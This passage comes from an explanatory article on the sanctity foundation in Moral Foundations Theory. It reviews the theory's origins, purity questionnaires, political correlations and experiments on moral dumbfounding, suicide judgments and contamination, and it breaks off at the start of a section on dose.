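# Sanctity intuitions in Moral Foundations Theory: altering nature, refusing to act in moral dilemmas, and moral reasoning

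## What Moral Foundations Theory says about sanctity and degradation

Moral Foundations Theory is a theory in social psychology about the sources of moral judgment. According to the theory, all people share several innate sets of intuitions, called foundations, and each culture builds its own morality on them. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity is the concern with keeping bodies, souls and sacred things from degradation, and its characteristic emotion is disgust. Older papers and most questionnaires call this foundation purity.

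Care and fairness concern how people treat each other, but a violation of sanctity may have no victim, as when a family eats its dog after the dog has died of natural causes. Many people still call such acts wrong. Psychologists have used the sanctity foundation to explain why, and have extended the explanation to attitudes toward genetically modified food, gene editing and cloning. Philosophers have asked whether such a reaction is evidence that the act is wrong.

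### From three ethics to five foundations

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, thought that morality was about justice alone and that children come to understand it in stages. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that care was a second source of moral judgment. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel then defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare, and so classed rules about food or worship as social conventions. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, point out that in all three positions, morality is about protecting individuals.

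The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that this was true of most of the world. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller interviewed children and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and from Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park, a university neighborhood in Chicago. For example, according to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), the Brahmans thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so broke the rules about the pollution that death brings.

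Shweder sorted moral talk into three "ethics." In the ethic of autonomy, the world consists of individuals, and morality protects their rights and choices. In the ethic of community, the basic units are families, tribes and institutions, and duty and loyalty are valued. In the ethic of divinity, each person is assumed to be a soul housed in a body. Haidt and Graham quote Shweder as saying that this ethic protects "the spirit, the spiritual aspects of the human agent and 'nature' from degradation." This definition includes nature, but the lists of sanctity triggers that Haidt and his colleagues drew up later do not, so anyone who uses sanctity to explain opposition to altered genes or ecosystems has to show how nature is connected to sanctity.

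Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who had worked with Shweder, wanted to know which psychological systems underlie the three ethics. In *Intuitive Ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) counted how many of five scholarly works on human universals, cultural differences and the social life of other primates mentioned each moral concern. All five mentioned suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy. Haidt and Joseph added purity on other grounds, citing the purity laws of Judaism, Hinduism and Islam and research on disgust. They called the moralization of the body an "odd corner of moral life," at least to modern Westerners. In a footnote, they named loyalty to one's group as the best candidate for a fifth system.

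By 2007 loyalty was a full foundation, and Haidt and Graham had matched the five foundations to Shweder's three ethics. Care and fairness underlie the ethic of autonomy, loyalty and authority underlie community, and purity alone underlies divinity. Haidt's *The Righteous Mind* (2012) then presented the theory to general readers. In its chapter on sanctity, excerpted in the blog post *behavioral immune system* (2016), Haidt grants that feelings of stain and pollution are irrational from a utilitarian point of view, which counts only effects on welfare, but says they make perfect sense within the ethic of divinity.

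### The theory's four claims

In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) reduce the theory to four claims and write that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one failed.

In Moral Foundations Theory, "innate" means organized in advance of experience, like a first draft that experience then revises. The model for this idea is an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook with young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. Monkeys that watched a video of an adult reacting with fear to a plastic snake learned the fear from a single showing, but those that watched an adult react with fear to flowers did not learn to fear flowers. Evolution had prepared the monkeys to learn to fear snakes but not flowers, and the theory holds that children are similarly prepared to learn some moral lessons more easily than others.

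Children start with the same innate first draft of morality, and culture revises it. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods until the gesture and the feeling behind it become automatic. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little sense of hierarchy.

Moral Foundations Theory also claims that people usually make moral judgments through quick feelings of approval or disapproval, and reason afterward, mostly to defend those judgments to others. Haidt had argued for this in 2001, calling it the social intuitionist model. The model allows that reasoning can change minds, but Haidt writes in a summary of his research that this happens mostly between people, through talk, gossip and argument.

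Finally, there are many foundations because our ancestors faced many recurring social problems. Critics attack this pluralism more directly than any other part of the theory. One rival theory, dyadic morality, traces every moral judgment to the single perception of an agent harming a vulnerable victim.

The list of five foundations is separate from the theory's four claims. Graham and colleagues expect the list to change and insist only that there is more than one foundation. The theory could therefore survive the loss of sanctity as a distinct foundation, and a successful defense of sanctity would not by itself establish the rest of the theory. Graham and colleagues also propose that a foundation must be applied in judging third parties, produce automatic emotional reactions, be widespread across cultures, and be supported by evidence of innate preparation and a sound evolutionary account.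 Butterfill's lecture notes on Moral Foundations Theory raise the worry that nothing may meet all of these criteria, since the evidence on how far emotion drives moral intuition is mixed.

### How disgust at disease could become a moral concern

The evolutionary explanation for sanctity intuitions begins with infection. Graham and colleagues list several changes that exposed early hominids to more parasites and pathogens: they came down from the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and ate a wider diet with more meat, some of it scavenged. *Body, Psyche and Culture* (Haidt et al., 1997) describes a problem that comes with a varied diet, which the psychologist Paul Rozin calls the "omnivore's dilemma." A new food may be nourishing or poisonous, so omnivores approach it with a kind of fearful interest.

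On this account, disgust evolved to help people avoid infection. People with a "behavioral immune system," a readiness to avoid likely sources of infection, did better than people who had to judge each food, friend or mate by look and smell alone. The original triggers of disgust were excrement, rotting corpses, scavenging animals and the visibly sick.

The theory links disgust to morality by distinguishing between original and current triggers. A mental system that evolved to detect one set of things may now respond to a much larger set. For example, pictures of baby seals set off a protective feeling that evolved for one's own children. Haidt and Joseph suggest that cultures similarly expanded disgust into rules about diet, hygiene, menstruation, sex and the handling of the dead. Once a rule existed, breaking it was enough to set off a flash of disapproval, whether or not germs were involved.

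Religion gave the rules a rationale. If the body is a temple with something divine inside, its owner is not free to use it however they like. Haidt and Graham describe the resulting ranking of people, with those ruled by lust or gluttony at the bottom and the chaste and pious at the top. Haidt also uses the foundation to explain why people treat flags, crosses and holy places as priceless. People can also feel disgust toward those whose work brings them near corpses or excrement, as with the lowest castes in India. Haidt and Joseph note that adults can teach racism by evoking disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness, as Hitler did with Jews.

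Many researchers accept that disgust evolved to keep people away from disease. This explains why someone would avoid a corpse, but the theory needs a further argument to explain why the same person would condemn a stranger's sex life, and that part is less well supported. The list of current triggers has also changed. In 2004, Haidt and Joseph's examples were taboo ideas such as communism and racism, while the 2013 version lists immigration and deviant sexuality. Neither list comes with a rule for predicting new triggers, so researchers could easily add genetically modified corn after finding that people dislike it.

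### Measuring sanctity

Most of the evidence about sanctity comes from surveys. The standard one is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, which has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Each rating is from 0 to 5, so a foundation score runs from 0 to 30.

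| Part | What the purity items ask about |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether someone violated standards of purity and decency |
| Relevance | Whether someone did something disgusting |
| Relevance | Whether someone acted in a way God would approve of |
| Agreement | That people should not do disgusting things, even harmless ones |
| Agreement | That some acts are wrong because they are unnatural |
| Agreement | That chastity is an important and valuable virtue |

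Politically moderate Americans average 12.6 on purity, their lowest score on any foundation. Their average for care is 20.2.

The wording and format of these items affect how to interpret later findings. One item is about God, so religious people will tend to score higher whatever they feel about contamination. Another is directly about whether unnatural acts are wrong. If people who agree with it also object to engineered food, part of that relationship may be one opinion measured twice. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analyzed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fit them much better once it separated the relevance items from the agreement items. Researchers also disagree about whether the purity items measure a single concern. Zakharin and Bates found that they split into purity and sanctity factors, and Gray and colleagues, in *Problem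 of Purity*, count about nine understandings of "purity".

Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire in 2023, partly because the old one worked poorly outside Western samples. They started with 116 candidate statements, tried them in several countries, and ended with 36, which they tested on 3,902 people in 19 nations. They also dropped the relevance questions and split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, so there are now six.

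The six new purity items cover the value of chastity, the value of virginity before marriage, unease about a harmless sexual fetish, unease about foul language, a preference for natural medicines over chemically identical man-made ones, and the idea that the human body is like a temple. What they have in common is mainly an attitude to sex, as their factor loadings show. A factor loading measures how closely an item follows the factor that a group of items shares, and a value near 1 means very closely. The chastity and virginity items load at 0.84 and 0.79, while the natural-medicine item, which is the closest to questions about altering nature, loads at 0.25. The temple item comes straight from the theory's description of sanctity, but it loads at only 0.21 and follows the authority factor more closely, at 0.37.

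PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) summarizes the cross-national finding that purity varied more with culture than any other foundation, and that less Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies (the "WEIRD" in the paper's title) endorsed it more. But national averages are comparable only if people with the same degree of concern answer the items in the same way. Atari and colleagues treat a violation rate of 25 percent as the acceptable limit on this test. The rate for the baseline levels of the purity items was 39.5 percent, and the temple item performed worst. They advise caution in comparing nations on purity. Shweder's interviews make it hard to doubt that cultures differ over purity, but the survey is a poor guide to how much they differ.

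### The political pattern

The best-known finding with these measures concerns politics, and it rests on correlations. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two measures rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship; at 0, they have no straight-line relationship; at −1, one falls exactly as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable for a survey, leaves 91 percent of the variation unaccounted for. A correlation also doesn't show which measure causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Several of the figures below are standardized regression coefficients, written β, which can be read on roughly the same scale but are calculated with other measured traits held constant.

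In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) predicted that liberals would base their morality mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives would draw on all five foundations about equally. Graham and his colleagues call the other three foundations, loyalty, authority and sanctity, "binding" because they hold groups together.

In their first study, 1,613 adults rated the moral relevance of 15 considerations. The more conservative people were, the more relevant they found the three binding foundations, and the less relevant they found care and fairness. The pattern held in the United States, in Britain and among respondents from elsewhere. Liberals rated purity low but did not dismiss it altogether. In the second study, 2,212 Americans responded to concrete moral statements, and the relationship was stronger. For purity, β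 was 0.57 with age, gender, income and education held constant.

In the third study, the researchers asked 8,193 visitors to a website how much money they would need to perform various unpleasant acts in secret, with "never for any amount" as the last option. The purity acts included signing away one's soul on a piece of paper, having a tail surgically attached, and receiving safe blood from a convicted child molester. Conservatives again wanted more money than liberals for the purity acts, but β was only 0.11 with religious attendance held constant. The first two studies did not measure religious attendance, so religion may account for some of their larger purity effects.

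Contrary to the prediction, conservatives in the same analysis were also slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness. Graham, Haidt and Nosek suggest that conservatives are more averse to moral trade-offs in general. That possibility matters for the trolley cases, because a general refusal to make trade-offs could look like a concern for sanctity even when it has nothing to do with disgust or the body.

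In the fourth study, they counted words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. Words from the purity list made up 0.64 percent of the Baptist text and 0.25 percent of the Unitarian text. The purity words whose frequency differed most were "holy," "sin," "sins" and "sinner," so the comparison may reflect theology as much as politics.

Atari and colleagues report that other researchers have replicated the difference between liberals and conservatives several times, citing a multi-laboratory project led by Richard Klein (2018) and a meta-analysis by J. Matias Kivikangas and colleagues (2021). Butterfill is more skeptical and calls much of the evidence for the theory's main applications quite weak at best. He cites two papers led by Don Davis, one finding that the pattern replicates poorly in Black samples and the other that the purity scale works differently for religious and nonreligious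 people. These positions are compatible. The direction of the difference looks solid in the populations that researchers have sampled most, but a given purity score need not mean the same thing for a believer and an atheist.

### Trolley cases and their labels

Much of the research on refusing to act uses a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander is on a bridge over the track with a large stranger and can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger.

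Psychologists call a decision to accept the sacrifice utilitarian, after the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They call a refusal deontological, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. These labels describe a person's answer, not the motive for it. A person may refuse to push because they respect a rule against killing, find touching the stranger repellent, or prefer to leave things alone. Someone who agrees to push may care a great deal about the five people, or very little about the one.

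### What it would mean for an intuition to track moral reasoning

People who ask whether sanctity intuitions "track" moral reasoning may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether a person has reasons for a moral verdict. Haidt and Joseph report that American college students felt flashes of disgust at stories about eating a dead pet or harmless cannibalism, then struggled to justify them. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone keeps a verdict while admitting to having no reason for it. But failing to state a reason doesn't show that a person lacks one, since people can often recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to give the rule.

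Another question is whether the verdict changes when the person thinks longer or hears a good argument. This is separate from whether they can give reasons, since someone may defend a view fluently and never change it, or have no reasons for a view and drop it after a minute's thought. The theory's claim that intuition comes first implies that private reflection will seldom overturn a verdict, and experiments can test this.

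Surveys alone cannot settle whether the sanctity intuition is a reliable guide to what is wrong. Graham and colleagues write that their project is descriptive and takes no position on who is morally right. But critics of sanctity can use their evolutionary account to make a debunking argument. They can argue that if disgust evolved to detect germs, its cause has nothing to do with moral truth, so the feeling doesn't support the moral belief. A defender can reply that concern for suffering also evolved, in the care of infants, and that hardly anyone takes this as a reason to ignore that concern.

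## The story of harmless incest: do people have reasons for their verdict?

The best-known evidence that people can lack reasons for a moral verdict comes from responses to a short story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark. They are college students on summer vacation in France. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide that having sex would be interesting and fun. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom too. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night secret, which makes them feel closer. After reading the story, participants say whether what Julie and Mark did was OK.

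Most people who read the story say it was wrong for the siblings to have sex. Haidt and two colleagues wrote it to rule out the usual objections to incest. Two forms of contraception make a pregnancy very unlikely, both siblings are willing adults, nobody else finds out, and their relationship seems to improve. Someone who still objects appears to have no basis except disgust, and Moral Foundations Theory counts disgust at forbidden sex as a sanctity intuition.

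### The original study

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) tested the story on 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The psychology department at Lund University in Sweden published their report, *Moral dumbfounding*, in its own series, and it never went through peer review.

Each student worked through five tasks. One was the incest story, and another was a story about a pathology lab worker who cooks and eats a piece of a donated human body. Two tasks involved disgust or unease without a moral question. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilized cockroach into a glass of juice and asked the student to drink the juice. In the other, the student could earn two dollars by signing a paper that sold their soul to the experimenter, with a note at the bottom that the contract wasn't binding. For comparison, the students judged the Heinz dilemma, Kohlberg's story about a man who could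 steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected this dilemma to make people reason.

The interviewer asked for a verdict and the reasons for it, then argued against whatever the student said. For example, the interviewer reminded students who mentioned birth defects about the contraception, and told those who called the act disgusting that this didn't make it wrong. After each task, the students rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling.

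Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20 percent of the students in the incest task thought at the start that what the siblings did was OK, and 32 percent thought so by the end. The other 68 percent still objected, and Royzman and colleagues read this as the study's implied rate of dumbfounding. That is a high estimate, since it includes any student who still had a reason at the end. Björklund and colleagues themselves had no single measure of dumbfounding. They counted several signs, chiefly "unsupported declarations" such as "It's just wrong to do that!" and admissions that the student couldn't explain the verdict.

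Students showed both signs more often with the incest story than with the Heinz dilemma. Butterfill's lecture *Moral Dumbfounding* rightly puts great weight on this comparison. Almost anyone will run out of arguments against a determined interviewer, so the number of baffled students is weak evidence on its own. A difference between two stories that the same students discussed with the same interviewer is harder to dismiss.

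### Haidt's conclusion

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001), which introduced the social intuitionist model, used these interviews as evidence that reasoning usually doesn't cause moral judgment. On this account, people who hear about Julie and Mark feel a flash of revulsion and know at once that the act was wrong. Then they look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember that the couple used contraception, or they bring up emotional damage, then remember that the story ended happily. If those reasons had produced the verdict, losing them should have weakened it. Since people mostly keep their verdict, Haidt concluded that they had put the reasons together afterward to defend it.

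Haidt later told the philosopher Tamler Sommers in an interview (Sommers, 2005) that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes." Some students were flustered when they ran out of reasons. Scott Murphy, who interviewed the students, described others as "comfortably dumbfounded" because they calmly said it was just wrong and offered no further reasons.

In 2008, Haidt and Björklund described a second experiment in which half of the participants did an attention task at the same time. The task made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade. Haidt's account predicts this result if explaining a verdict takes effort but reaching one doesn't. The 2000 report doesn't include this experiment, so its details are hard to assess.

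Haidt's argument works only if the story removed the students' reasons for their verdict. Telling students that Julie and Mark came to no harm doesn't ensure this, because they may not believe it.

### Do people believe that nobody was harmed?

Royzman and colleagues checked this by asking 24 undergraduates to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (an average rating of 83). They doubted that the two would never do it again (37), that their relationship would be unharmed (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

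The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, using a slightly safer story in which the siblings also had no regrets. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of them changed their verdict. On average, they chose about two reasons from a prepared list at first, but only 0.28 after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which makes them dumbfounded by Haidt's standards.

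The interviewer then asked what they actually believed. All 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 also expected it to damage the relationship. When the interviewer pointed out that they had withdrawn reasons they still believed, most said they had felt pressured or assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

But expecting harm wasn't enough to make someone condemn the siblings. Of the seven students who had no objection to what Julie and Mark did, five expected bad consequences. Only one of the seven expected the siblings' relationship to suffer, so that expectation much better separated the students who objected from those who didn't.

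In the last study, the researchers looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings. They surveyed 53 students over a semester, asking for their verdict first and their relevant beliefs four weeks later. Students counted as lacking reasons only if they believed that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable when nobody gets hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the siblings.

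In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another decided that harmless acts could be wrong. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but stuck to his verdict. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2 percent.

That figure depends on the denominator. Most of the 53 students could never have counted as dumbfounded, because they either had a reason or saw nothing wrong. Of the 14 who could have, four had at first condemned the siblings without a reason. Comparing the groups is more informative. Ten of the 14 students without reasons thought the act was OK, while about 32 of the other 39 thought it wasn't. Verdicts matched beliefs far more closely than we would expect from Haidt's account.

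Royzman and colleagues also argue that Haidt can't easily treat sanctity as a moral foundation, as Moral Foundations Theory does, while treating people who appeal to it as having no reasons. If sanctity is a real moral concern, then "it's disgusting" and "it's unnatural" are reasons. The purity scale has an item on whether people should avoid disgusting acts that harm no one. Yet the interviewer in 2000 ruled such reasons out in advance, so a student who objected on grounds of sanctity would have had nothing left to say and would have looked dumbfounded.

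Similarly, students who said that incest is just wrong may have been stating a principle briefly. In the survey study, students who gave this kind of answer were more likely to hold, weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody suffers.

### The reply from McHugh and colleagues

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and colleagues have done most of the later work on dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, set out to measure it properly, because the original study had no specific measure and nobody had directly replicated it. In two computer-based studies, 20 and 16 percent of participants plainly admitted having no reason, which the researchers treated as the stricter sign of dumbfounding. Counting unsupported declarations as well raised the rates to 32 and 24 percent.

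Three years later, McHugh, McGann and colleagues answered Royzman directly in *Reasons or rationalizations*, arguing that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the verdict. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, he says, "Yeah exactly!" He has endorsed the competition as a reason, but he had already decided without it. Students who agree that incest might damage a relationship could be doing the same.

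They also object to the follow-up interviews. Royzman and colleagues had blamed dumbfounding on social pressure, but reduced their own count of dumbfounded students from four to one by applying social pressure in the opposite direction, confronting students with their inconsistencies and inviting them to revise their answers.

To avoid both problems, McHugh and colleagues put the incest story online and asked people to explain their verdict in their own words immediately after giving it. After some counterarguments, participants chose one of three answers: the siblings did nothing wrong, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only those who chose the last answer as dumbfounded. They then excluded people whose verdict might rest on a belief that harm would follow or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in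 itself, applying both stricter and looser criteria for exclusion. The results from their largest study, with 502 participants, were as follows.

| Whom the researchers excluded | People left | Dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with either principle, as in Royzman's study | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only people who agreed with a principle and had also written it down | 294 | 52 (18%) |
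| As above, but for harm, only people who also applied the principle to other risky activities | 345 | 69 (20%) |

Some evidence supports the looser rules in the bottom two rows. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behavior, 66 had agreed with a principle that was supposed to explain why people condemn it, so at least for them, agreeing with the principle didn't lead to condemnation.

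The consistency test is less convincing. To pass it, people who objected to incest because of the risk of harm also had to object to boxing, to contact sports such as rugby, and to risky activities in general. In the smaller study that introduced this test, only one of 111 participants passed. But someone can reasonably accept the risk of a broken nose in boxing and still object to incest because it might ruin a family. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may hold narrower principles about particular harms.

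The row with Royzman's own rule may be the best evidence that dumbfounding is real. These 84 people said they could believe no harm would follow and that harmless violations are acceptable, yet nine of them still called the act wrong and couldn't think of a reason. Two smaller studies by the same team found none out of 14 and two out of 20. Some of these people may have clicked carelessly, and someone who can't think of a reason during an online survey may still have one. Still, a rate of around 10 percent among people without an obvious reason is hard to reconcile with Royzman's claim that the phenomenon barely exists. It is also far below the 68 percent in the original interviews.

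Dumbfounding isn't limited to sanctity, either. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), quoted in Butterfill's lecture, compared cultures and found that the story most likely to produce dumbfounding varied. In Western samples it was usually the incest story, and in China it was the one about eating human flesh. In India and in the Middle East and North Africa, it was the footbridge version of the trolley problem, which asks about pushing someone to their death, a clear case of harm. People who can't explain their verdict may therefore be relying on a rule they find hard to put into words, and disgust need not be involved.

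*The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) supports this by comparing people's verdicts on trolley cases with their explanations. Participants could generally cite the principle that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, but they generally did not cite the principle, also tested, that harm as a means to a goal is worse than harm as a side effect.

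### Risk as a reason

A participant who fully accepts that Julie and Mark came to no harm still has a reason to object, because the siblings couldn't have known in advance that it would turn out well. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, and nobody thinks they are confused. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that many people judge taboo acts in the same way.

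The researchers softened the story by making Julie and Mark first cousins, so that verdicts would vary more. Among 238 American adults, those who thought harm had been more likely also tended to think the act was more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64. For the story about eating human flesh, the correlation was 0.42. The researchers then tested whether thoughts of risk affect the verdict in an experiment with 636 people. Half read about three ways the act could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The others read about three irrelevant differences, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Thinking about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale for the cousins' story, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the story about eating human flesh.

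So risk influences the verdict, but not by much. People who read only about Switzerland still rated both acts above the middle of the scale, although some of them had presumably thought of the risks themselves.

In the same research, disgust was more strongly correlated with judgments of wrongness than risk was. In a sample of 205 people, ratings of wrongness correlated at 0.80 with ratings of disgust at the cousins and at 0.61 with ratings of risk. Disgusted people also saw more risk. The published correlations imply that the correlation between risk and wrongness falls to about 0.18 among people who are equally disgusted, while disgust still correlates with wrongness at about 0.67 among people who see equal risk.

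This looks like the reverse of what Royzman and colleagues found. In their survey, disgust no longer significantly predicted the verdict once they accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive. The results may differ because the two teams measured disgust differently. Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they felt, and in everyday English "disgusted" can mean "morally appalled," so the rating may partly repeat the verdict. Royzman and colleagues asked about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which are closer to the disgust in the theory's evolutionary account. But with only 53 students, they could easily have missed a modest effect of disgust.

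According to dyadic morality, people who see a wrong tend to see a victim as well, so they may expect Julie and Mark to suffer because they already disapprove of what they did. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but reply that the students sincerely held the belief and so still had a reason. That is a fair answer to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't address Haidt's claim that the reasons come after the verdict.

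### Can a good argument change the verdict?

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether changing the reasons people hear changes their verdicts. Participants read about Julie and Mark and an argument defending them. Some got a weak argument, that the siblings' lovemaking adds to the amount of love in the world. Others got a much stronger one, that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produced unhealthy children during human evolution, and that this disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. Some participants had to answer right away, while others had to wait two minutes first.

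People who had time to think were more accepting of the siblings after the strong argument than after the weak one. The quality of the argument made no reliable difference among people who answered immediately. This suggests that reasoning can change a verdict, because if it only defended verdicts, the strong argument should have worked no better than the weak one, even when people had time to think.

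Haidt's model allows for people to change each other's minds, and here the argument came from someone else. But participants had to spend time thinking about the argument alone as well as hear it, and Haidt expects such private reflection to matter only rarely. The result concerns average ratings, so it doesn't show how many individuals switched from condemning the siblings to accepting them.

The other counterarguments changed few verdicts. Nobody changed their verdict when Royzman and colleagues reran the original interview, and only 42 of the 502 people in McHugh's largest study did, mostly to or from a neutral position. Those counterarguments repeated that nobody was harmed, which many participants didn't believe. Paxton's strong argument may have worked better because it gave people a reason to distrust the feeling itself. But reflection doesn't always make people more permissive. Kara-Yakoubian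 (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules.

### Suicide and the tainted soul

The dispute over Julie and Mark is about whether people see any harm in what they did. Everyone can see that suicide causes harm, but that may not be why people condemn it. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Tainting the soul*, asked American adults to read eight invented obituaries. Half of the participants read that the deaths were suicides and half that they were homicides, but the texts were otherwise identical. Participants rated how morally wrong each death was, how much harm it caused, how angry and disgusted it made them, and whether it had tainted the purity of the dead person's soul.

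For homicide, people who saw more harm gave harsher verdicts, and beliefs about the soul made no significant difference. For suicide, believing that the soul was tainted correlated with judging the act wrong at 0.64, compared with 0.26 for harm, and harm no longer significantly predicted the verdict once the researchers controlled for beliefs about the soul. A second study asked separately about harm to other people, to the person who died and to God, and found much the same result. Rottman and colleagues show in a supplement that, in both studies, the link between purity and the verdict remained among participants who were neither religious nor conservative.

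Gray (2014), a leading defender of dyadic morality, disputed this in *Harm concerns predict moral judgments of suicide*. He objected that the researchers had excluded the fastest participants, kept an unusual case that distorted one result, and had too few people to detect an effect of harm. The original team, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), reanalyzed all six of their studies with looser exclusions. They report in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* that purity accounted for 34.5 percent of the variation in verdicts and harm for 5.6 percent. Gray was right that harm sometimes matters, but it mattered much less than purity.

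These are still correlations, and the question about the soul is hard to interpret. For many people, "suicide taints the soul" may mean nearly the same thing as "suicide is a sin." If so, their answer would tend to match their verdict whether or not a distinct concern for purity had produced that verdict.

Rottman and colleagues also asked people to rate two explanations of why suicide is wrong: that it directly hurts other people, and that it disrespects the sacredness and purity of the self. On average, people agreed more with the explanation about harm, by 5.26 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. But harm hardly predicted their verdicts, so the researchers concluded that people either didn't know or didn't accurately report why they condemned suicide.

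The study's own results suggest instead that people knew their reason and reported it when someone offered them the words. Agreement with the purity explanation correlated with people's verdicts at 0.76, higher than any other measure in the study, while agreement with the harm explanation correlated at only 0.08. The people who condemned suicide most severely were generally the ones who said that it violates the sacredness of the self. Part of this correlation could come from the wording, since anyone who doesn't think suicide is wrong will hesitate to agree that it's wrong for any particular reason. But the harm explanation began the same way and showed almost no correlation.

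The higher average for harm is also easy to explain, since most people, whatever they think of suicide, will agree that it hurts those left behind. Because nearly everyone shares this belief, it can't explain why only some people condemn suicide, though it may be part of their reason for doing so. We can use averages to see which explanation is more popular and correlations to see which one distinguishes harsh judges from lenient ones, but we can't use either to learn what went on in a particular person's mind.

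Experiments that change the facts of the case come closer to showing whether people have reasons for their verdict. In *What drives opposition to suicide?*, Landy and Shah varied ten features of a suicide. People considered the act wrong in every version, but seven of the features changed how wrong they thought it was. These included whether the person had a painful and incurable illness, had close relationships, or had decided on impulse.

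## Experiments on dose and intention: do sanctity judgments follow different rules from harm judgments?

Landy and Shah changed the facts of a suicide to learn which ones affected people's verdicts. Psychologists have used the same method to test whether sanctity is a separate moral concern. The difference in subject between murder and incest is weak evidence for two moral foundations, because anyone can divide moral rules by subject in as many ways as they like. Dungan and Young, in *Understanding the adaptive functions of morality from a cognitive psychological perspective*, note that researchers could add industriousness, modesty and wastefulness, and perhaps hundreds more. They propose a stricter test, which checks whether a rule that people follow when they judge one kind of wrong also applies when they judge another.

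If sanctity judgments have their own psychology, facts that aggravate or excuse a harm should matter either more or less when the offense is incest or eating human flesh. Researchers have mostly studied how much of the offense occurred and whether the person intended it.

### The laundered sweater

The prediction about dose comes from research on contamination. In 1989, Paul Rozin and colleagues asked Americans to imagine wearing a sweater that had belonged to an unsavory person. People found the idea extremely disagreeable, even if the sweater had been thoroughly laundered. Laundering removes sweat and germs, so the amount of either can't explain the objection. People responded as if the owner had passed on an essence that has no amount, so that the slightest contact taints a thing completely.

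Harm judgments don't usually follow a contamination rule. Suppose we score wrongness from 0 to 100 and each punch a person throws adds 6 points, so one punch scores 6 and ten score 60. Now suppose a contamination rule applies to handling corpses for fun, and the first corpse scores 60 while later ones add nothing. Cutting the number of offenses from ten to one would lower the score by 54 points for punches but not at all for corpses, where only stopping altogether would lower it.

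### Does the amount matter?

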